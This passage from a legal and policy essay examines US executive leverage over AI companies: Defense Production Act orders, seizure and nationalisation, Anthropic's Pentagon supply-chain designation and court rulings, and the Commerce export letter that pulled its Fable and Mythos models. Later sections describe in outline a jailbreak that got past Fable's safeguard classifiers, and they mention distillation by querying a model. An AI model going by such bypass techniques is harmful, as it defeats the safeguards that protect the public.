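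Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court. A company that defied a formal order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene within days. The threat of an order might be enough. Other leading companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic refused, pointing out that the government was calling it a security risk and its product essential to security. When the deadline came, the administration cut the company off instead of compelling it. Truman never had to bargain with Hanford's builders over what he could do with plutonium, so in this respect the executive is weaker than it was with the bomb. But one refusal is weak evidence that firms can generally hold out, especially when their competitors have given way.

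Congress can also limit this power by declining to renew the Act, most of which expires without renewal. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap funding bill moved the next expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a longer renewal that would confine Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That restriction would matter less than it might seem, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

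### Seizure and its price

Title I of the Defense Production Act can give the government the use of a model and perhaps some direction over its maker, but it does not transfer the company or its weights. Title II of the original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

A president without such a statute faces *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman expected a strike to close the country's steel mills during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take them over. Title II was still in force, but the government considered its procedures too slow, and Truman relied on his constitutional powers instead. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and he noted that Congress had considered and rejected this kind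 of seizure in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson added, in an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized an AI company today would be in a worse position than Truman, because Title II no longer exists.

The case is better understood as a limit on presidents who act without a statute than as a limit on the Defense Production Act, which is how Ackerman treats it in Forever Wars. Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI company, as it had authorised the wartime takeover of the railways before Woodrow Wilson carried it out in 1917. Private ownership therefore protects a company much better against seizure by a president acting alone than against seizure authorised by Congress.

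Even Congress would have to pay to take over an AI company, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which usually means market value. Anthropic's February 2026 valuation was more than twelve times the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all its Defense Production Act work in fiscal year 2027. Taking only a copy of the model weights might cost less, since the company would keep the original, but the government would probably still owe compensation. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the same clause.

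The government can avoid both problems by buying shares from a willing seller. Lisa Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts federal stakes in 40 companies and describes them as attempts to gain control rather than rescues. Benjamin Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, argues that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis for its purchases and that the likely justifications fail. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), mocks the Republicans who support such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

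The government's control over a firm would depend on the votes attached to its stake. A minority holding of ordinary shares would bring little control, since the other owners could outvote the government. To get more, it would have to negotiate special rights, such as the "golden share" in US Steel that it obtained in 2025, which gives the president a veto over certain company decisions. With such rights, a president could direct a firm even if the government owned little of it.

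### The dispute over nationalisation

Some heads of technology companies have themselves raised the prospect of a government takeover. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for the government to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Futurism reported that he also said nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that an industry that took people's office jobs and also antagonised the military was inviting nationalisation.

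In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) supports nationalising the AI companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and argues that control of it is a question of sovereignty. Some readers took an earlier version for a bailout plan, and one told him that France had paid owners heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He answered that the AI owners should get nothing, and that the Defense Production Act could be used to take the companies. The Constitution's compensation clause is an obstacle to this. His 2025 essay was more careful, and allowed that the Act might not stretch to outright nationalisation. He expected instead that AI would crash and the companies would beg for rescue, at which point the government could set contract prices just short of confiscation or put the firms into receivership. He also wanted Congress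 to restore the Act's Title II, and was willing to add justices to the Supreme Court to overturn *Youngstown*.

Thierer opposes every form of nationalisation, from "hard" forms, in which the government owns the companies, to "soft" ones such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting firms try and fail, and that under public ownership officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also fears for free speech. He would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

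Thierer's case about innovation is plausible but not decisive. The Manhattan Project succeeded as a state monopoly, but it had one customer and a product whose purpose everyone understood, whereas the public uses an AI model for thousands of tasks. If the aim is to limit presidential power, his worry about officials choosing is the stronger argument. Ackerman proposes to use "the sprawling growth of presidential authority" against the oligarchs, which assumes that he will trust the president who uses it, but a later president would inherit control of the same companies.

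Supporters of public ownership could reply that Congress might put the companies under an independent board. Congress tried something similar in 1946, when it put nuclear weapons under five civilian commissioners, but two years later NSC-30 reserved the decision to use them for the president.

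## AI companies as partners of the executive and as checks on it

When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric kept the plutonium works running. DuPont was free to leave and suffered no harm for it, but its departure did not limit what the president could do with the bomb.

A company checks the executive only if it can refuse what the executive asks, it can survive refusing, and the executive cannot easily replace it. The first condition fails if a valid legal order, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, compels the company to comply. The second fails if the executive can ruin the company, because the refusal then lasts only as long as the company does, and other firms learn not to refuse. The third fails if a competitor will supply the same thing on the executive's terms. The company then avoids taking part in something it objects to, which may matter a great deal to its employees,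 but the executive goes ahead anyway.

AI companies are usually partners of the executive, and Anthropic was one until early 2026. Its dispute with the Pentagon tests all three conditions, and litigation has put an unusual amount of detail on record.

### From partner to security risk

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. A July 2025 contract with the company was worth up to $200 million over two years. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches.

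Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Both bans were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep them. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it could not change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

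In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked to replace Anthropic's list with a single rule allowing it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision, a judgement that could change with a better model. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. That objection would apply even if Claude never made a mistake, and it explains why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him.

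On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On January 9, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

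When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable. But he said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He raised the Defense Production Act and also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 27 February. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered in private to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

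The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened the company with "the Full Power of the Presidency" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said military contractors could have no dealings with Anthropic. Agencies began dropping Claude the same day, including non-military ones such as the Office of Personnel Management.

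Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems, with a deadline of 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice that it had been designated a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

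### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, and much of the later disagreement between the courts comes from differences in their wording. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power to heads of agencies generally. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Under the 2018 Act, the agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to reply, although it can delay both in an emergency. Only the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) can hear a challenge under that Act. No court had interpreted either statute, according to Lawfare, and nobody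 knew of an American company that the government had designated under them.

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under section 3252, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott on 26 March, 17 days after the company filed. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the administration complied and let employees and contractors keep using Claude. The piece takes this as proof that nobody in government really expected sabotage. That is a little strong, since officials also obey court orders they disagree with.

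On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model. It still claimed that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk rose as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence that officials were punishing speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She added that the same two bans had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared the company and praised its work. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving no prior notice, and that section 3252 did not authorise Hegseth's boycott.

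Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his own authority and accepted that the Pentagon may choose whatever AI vendor it likes. The Pentagon can therefore buy from another company instead of accepting Anthropic's limits.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, began with the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the argument over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow, so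 neither requires malice. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had objected that it has no remote switch. The majority answered, in the opinion's best point, that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot rely forever on old models "trapped in amber". In reply to a similar argument, Lin said that the Pentagon tests every version before using it. Testing helps, but it finds only the behaviour that somebody thinks to test for. But the same problem exists with every AI company, as the government had conceded in California, and Anthropic stood out because it had refused a contract term.

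The evidence about past refusals is weaker than the majority suggested. In the best-documented incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 Act. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and she interpreted it in light of those earlier items. She thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology firms, opposes the ruling. Henderson thought the Act did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government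 dislikes. She warned that under the majority's definition, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Frazier (2026) sides with Henderson in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's discussions of the bill described a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better, because if declining to allow a use counts as denying it, almost any software licence with a restriction creates a supply-chain risk, and the Act's references to sabotage and malice add very little.

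The two courts also disagree about motive, which the wording of the statutes does not settle. The majority relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the term. But he refused in a public statement, so anger at the refusal and anger at the publicity would both fit the timing. Michael's memorandum mentions both. Henderson did not reach the question.

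For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that the request's supporters included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and a group of Catholic theologians. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that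 favoured the executive.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By OpenAI's public account, the contract allowed all lawful uses but set out limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, mostly by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud servers with its own safety software. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called such a safety layer "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days earlier.

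Amodei had an obvious interest in disparaging a competitor, but his complaint is at least half right. A limit that repeats existing law does nothing about surveillance that the law fails to cover, and the executive's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows. But a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to detect and block a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this arrangement risky for the company. If controlling a product to deny a use is enough for a designation, a working technical safeguard fits the definition better than Anthropic's unenforceable promise did.

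In March 2026 the GSA moved to extend the same rule to civilian agencies by circulating a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause would license the government to use a supplier's model for any lawful government purpose, and under it the model could not refuse requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A company that objected to one use by one agency would have to drop its objection or leave the federal civilian market. The clause would also leave little room for a deal like OpenAI's, in which a supplier accepts the government's principle but tries to keep some control over how the model behaves.

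### Did Anthropic check the executive?

Anthropic meets the first condition, with a qualification. It refused, and the administration never carried out its threat to compel it. But Anthropic refused only to change a contract and to supply future models on new terms. It could not withdraw the Claude models already running on military systems.

Anthropic also survived. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had written in alarm. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. She was probably right. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon contract. The danger came from Hegseth's attempt to cut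 the company off from private customers, and a court removed that danger within a month. If the court had taken longer, an AI company with the same principles might have given in.

Even the narrower designation that survives may frighten customers it does not legally cover. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

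The check mostly fails on the third condition. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a supplier because, as Hegseth had said, it had other vendors. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

Replacing Anthropic altogether proved harder. The president allowed six months for the change. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, and briefed officials across several agencies. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it less than two months after the president had declared that the government did not need or want Anthropic's technology. This demand gave Anthropic some bargaining power, though the officials wanted Mythos for cyber defence, which Anthropic was happy to support.

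By the three conditions, Anthropic did not check the executive on the two uses it had refused. But the company kept the administration in litigation for months, forced it to make its thin reasoning public, and won one of the two cases. A future defence secretary may want to avoid that, or may conclude from the D.C. Circuit's ruling that the administration's method works.

### A brake or a veto

Some people see the dispute as evidence that private ownership gives the country a check on the executive that it never had with the bomb. Unlike Hanford's contractors, Anthropic could attach conditions to its product, and by holding to them it forced a public debate about AI surveillance before Congress had passed any law on the subject. Its engineers also know things about the model's failures that a customer doesn't. Many people with experience of government did not find this threatening. Former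 service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity.

The opposing view is that an unelected company should not set limits on an elected government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that decisions about how to fight belong to the commander-in-chief. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority acknowledged competing risks and said that in a republic the president and the secretary must balance them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

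The best support for this view is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Lin treated the suggestion as an offer of flexibility, and perhaps Anthropic meant it as one. But if that was really the proposal, it was a bad one, because an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wait for a software company to return a call.

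Most of the time, Anthropic was claiming much less than a veto. Companies sell on terms, and customers who dislike the terms buy from someone else, so a firm that declines to supply autonomous weapons has not stopped the government from having them. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, which MLex quotes, Anthropic argued that Hegseth had found no malicious code and no covert foreign ties, only a refusal to remove two contractual restrictions.

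The two views are harder to reconcile than this suggests, because both depend on the third condition. If the Pentagon can easily replace Anthropic, the refusal takes nothing away from elected officials, but it also does little to restrain them. The refusal would be a real check if Anthropic alone could supply what the Pentagon needs, but then Hegseth's complaint would be largely correct.

The democratic argument supports limits set by Congress as much as those set by the president. The majority named the president and the secretary of war as the officials who must weigh the risks of military AI, and it left the choice to them because it read the 2018 Act as giving them that authority. A statute forbidding mass surveillance with AI would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which Anthropic's contract could not do.

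A company can also easily change its own limits. Anthropic had already approved offensive cyber operations for its government customers, and it gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. It was entitled to do both without anyone's permission. The two bans it kept depend on the continued goodwill of its management.

### When refusal would work

The most useful change would be a firmer rule against retaliation. The full D.C. Circuit could adopt Henderson's reading of the 2018 Act, or Congress could rewrite the definition to require an adversary, as in section 3252. A company would still risk losing the contract, which is fair, but it would not risk losing its other customers. Speed matters as much as the rule. Anthropic got a ruling in 17 days in one court but waited more than six months for a final decision in the other.

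A company would also need a way to check whether its customer keeps to the terms. On classified systems, the company would probably have to run the model itself, with cleared staff, or use an inspector whom both sides accept. Neither arrangement would help much if the D.C. Circuit's definition of manipulation stands.

Neither change would stop the executive from going to a competitor. To prevent that, the leading companies would all have to set the same limits, and they have strong commercial reasons not to. If they agreed to do so, they would risk an antitrust case. One company with a long technical lead could prevent it alone, but only while the lead lasted, which in this industry might be months. Even then, an agency that can accept a slightly weaker model may download an open-weight one, whose maker cannot refuse.

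## How the executive can stop a model it does not own

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from every customer in under five hours. Unlike Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which was about what the company would sell to the government, this intervention affected its sales to everyone else. The government did not own the models, and no statute required a licence to release one. This act of denial came ten days after the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI.

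### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds software flaws. It alarmed the officials responsible for protecting banks and other critical systems, and Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order. Under section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' skill at cyberattack to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help the government choose those partners. Another clause says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

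That clause came out of an argument inside the administration. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", secured the 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the obvious weakness that a major developer could decline to take part. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* identifies a less obvious weakness, which is that the order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners may have a model to themselves. The 30 days run until the partners get the model rather than until its public release, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict it to the partners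 indefinitely.

The disclaimer is also narrow, stating only that section 3 creates no licensing power. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which includes the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

### From a letter to a shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous). Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

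Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Several other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic.

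At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out, Americans included. The officials had asked that afternoon for the models to be taken down altogether, and they probably expected the rule about foreigners to have that effect.

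Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes this second letter, in which he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day.

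Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company promised at the end of the dispute. Government testers would get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and help from Anthropic staff. The company would also report serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this extended its existing work, and it wanted Congress to write such rules into law for all developers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". The executive had first denied access to the model, and the settlement also gave it some direction over the company.

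On 26 June, without having received a letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Altman called this "bad news" for users who had expected an open launch. The administration approved a general release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, since one of its executives had said that no lab should make such decisions alone, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

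### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks gave the administration's version the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that he described the export control as a reluctant step that would end once Anthropic patched the flaw. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick pause by Anthropic would have prevented the whole affair.

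Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes something much smaller. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic later tested the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. It tried at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, agreed that the response seemed out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

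Anthropic has the stronger case on the specific finding, although Moussouris got the report from Anthropic and the tests were the company's own. The government has not published its evidence. Its better argument is that only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, so even a harmless breach was a sign that somebody might manage a worse one. Anthropic itself had said that somebody would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But no developer knows how to make safeguards that nobody can get around, and a government that insisted on them would have to keep every such model off the market. The administration instead let Fable return with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

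The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the letter. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable was released. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off one such company quickly when asked. Others suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute, and Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order in public. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not targeted because none had reached Mythos's level. That would explain why the government targeted Anthropic, but the other companies' models also had the capability that the Amazon report demonstrated.

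### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. Two features of that system made the June letter possible.

The first is the "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco who shows restricted designs to a Canadian colleague has, legally, exported them to Canada. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this rule.

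The second is the "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check a public list to see whether a product needs a licence. In an "is informed" letter, the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, for something the general rules let it export without one. The department has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications get, and did not have to.

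Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, and much better than the one behind the supply-chain designation. Export law already covers intangible technology, and a model's weights fit that description well. The model's answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack arguably meet that definition. But to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be relied on to stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also doubted that using a model remotely is an export at all.

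The main weakness in the government's position is the doubt over whether remote use of a model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on a server. The bureau had long held that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which makes little sense if the department could already regulate it.

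Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access may give away some of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. It is hard to see why a similar possibility should make access to an AI model a deemed export.

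Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, and the letter weakened the government's case. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for barring a Canadian programmer. He also restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, which makes Rozenshtein's theory about answers harder to use. His other ground was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked him whether he had first followed the interagency and public notice process in the same statute. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Fortune that Lutnick's letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

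Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick ended the controls a week later by withdrawing the letter, before any court had to rule. Such suits are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge an agency's reasoning. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. The objection about remote use is that the department exceeded its authority, so the exemption would not block it.

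### The secret framework and the inquiries

The administration has not published the voluntary framework, which it says it finished by 1 August. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case that the executive now chooses which companies may release their products, and to whom, with no legal authority of any kind. The claim about legal authority goes too far, given the export statute. Without the document, outsiders cannot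 check whether the executive is making these choices.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claims three exemptions for it, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications inside the government. The third seems a poor fit for a document that Trump had told agencies to design with AI developers. A classified benchmark for hacking skill may well deserve secrecy, because publishing it could help attackers, but the reason for keeping the procedure for submitting a model secret is less clear.

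The executive has been adding other ways to pressure the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry could force changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission was then still gathering evidence, but it has made a company delete models before. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models built from customers' pictures without proper consent.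 To act against an AI company, though, it would need to show that the company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, and a company can build a dangerous model without deceiving anyone.

On 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to lead it, and it will consult religious organisations and consumers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the FTC's chairman as its other head. A presidential task force has no legal powers beyond those its members' agencies already hold, so it can't license a model. The choice of leaders matters more, because Congress set up the FTC to be independent of the White House, and its chairman is now helping to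 run the president's AI policy while his agency investigates two of the companies.

### A licence from Congress

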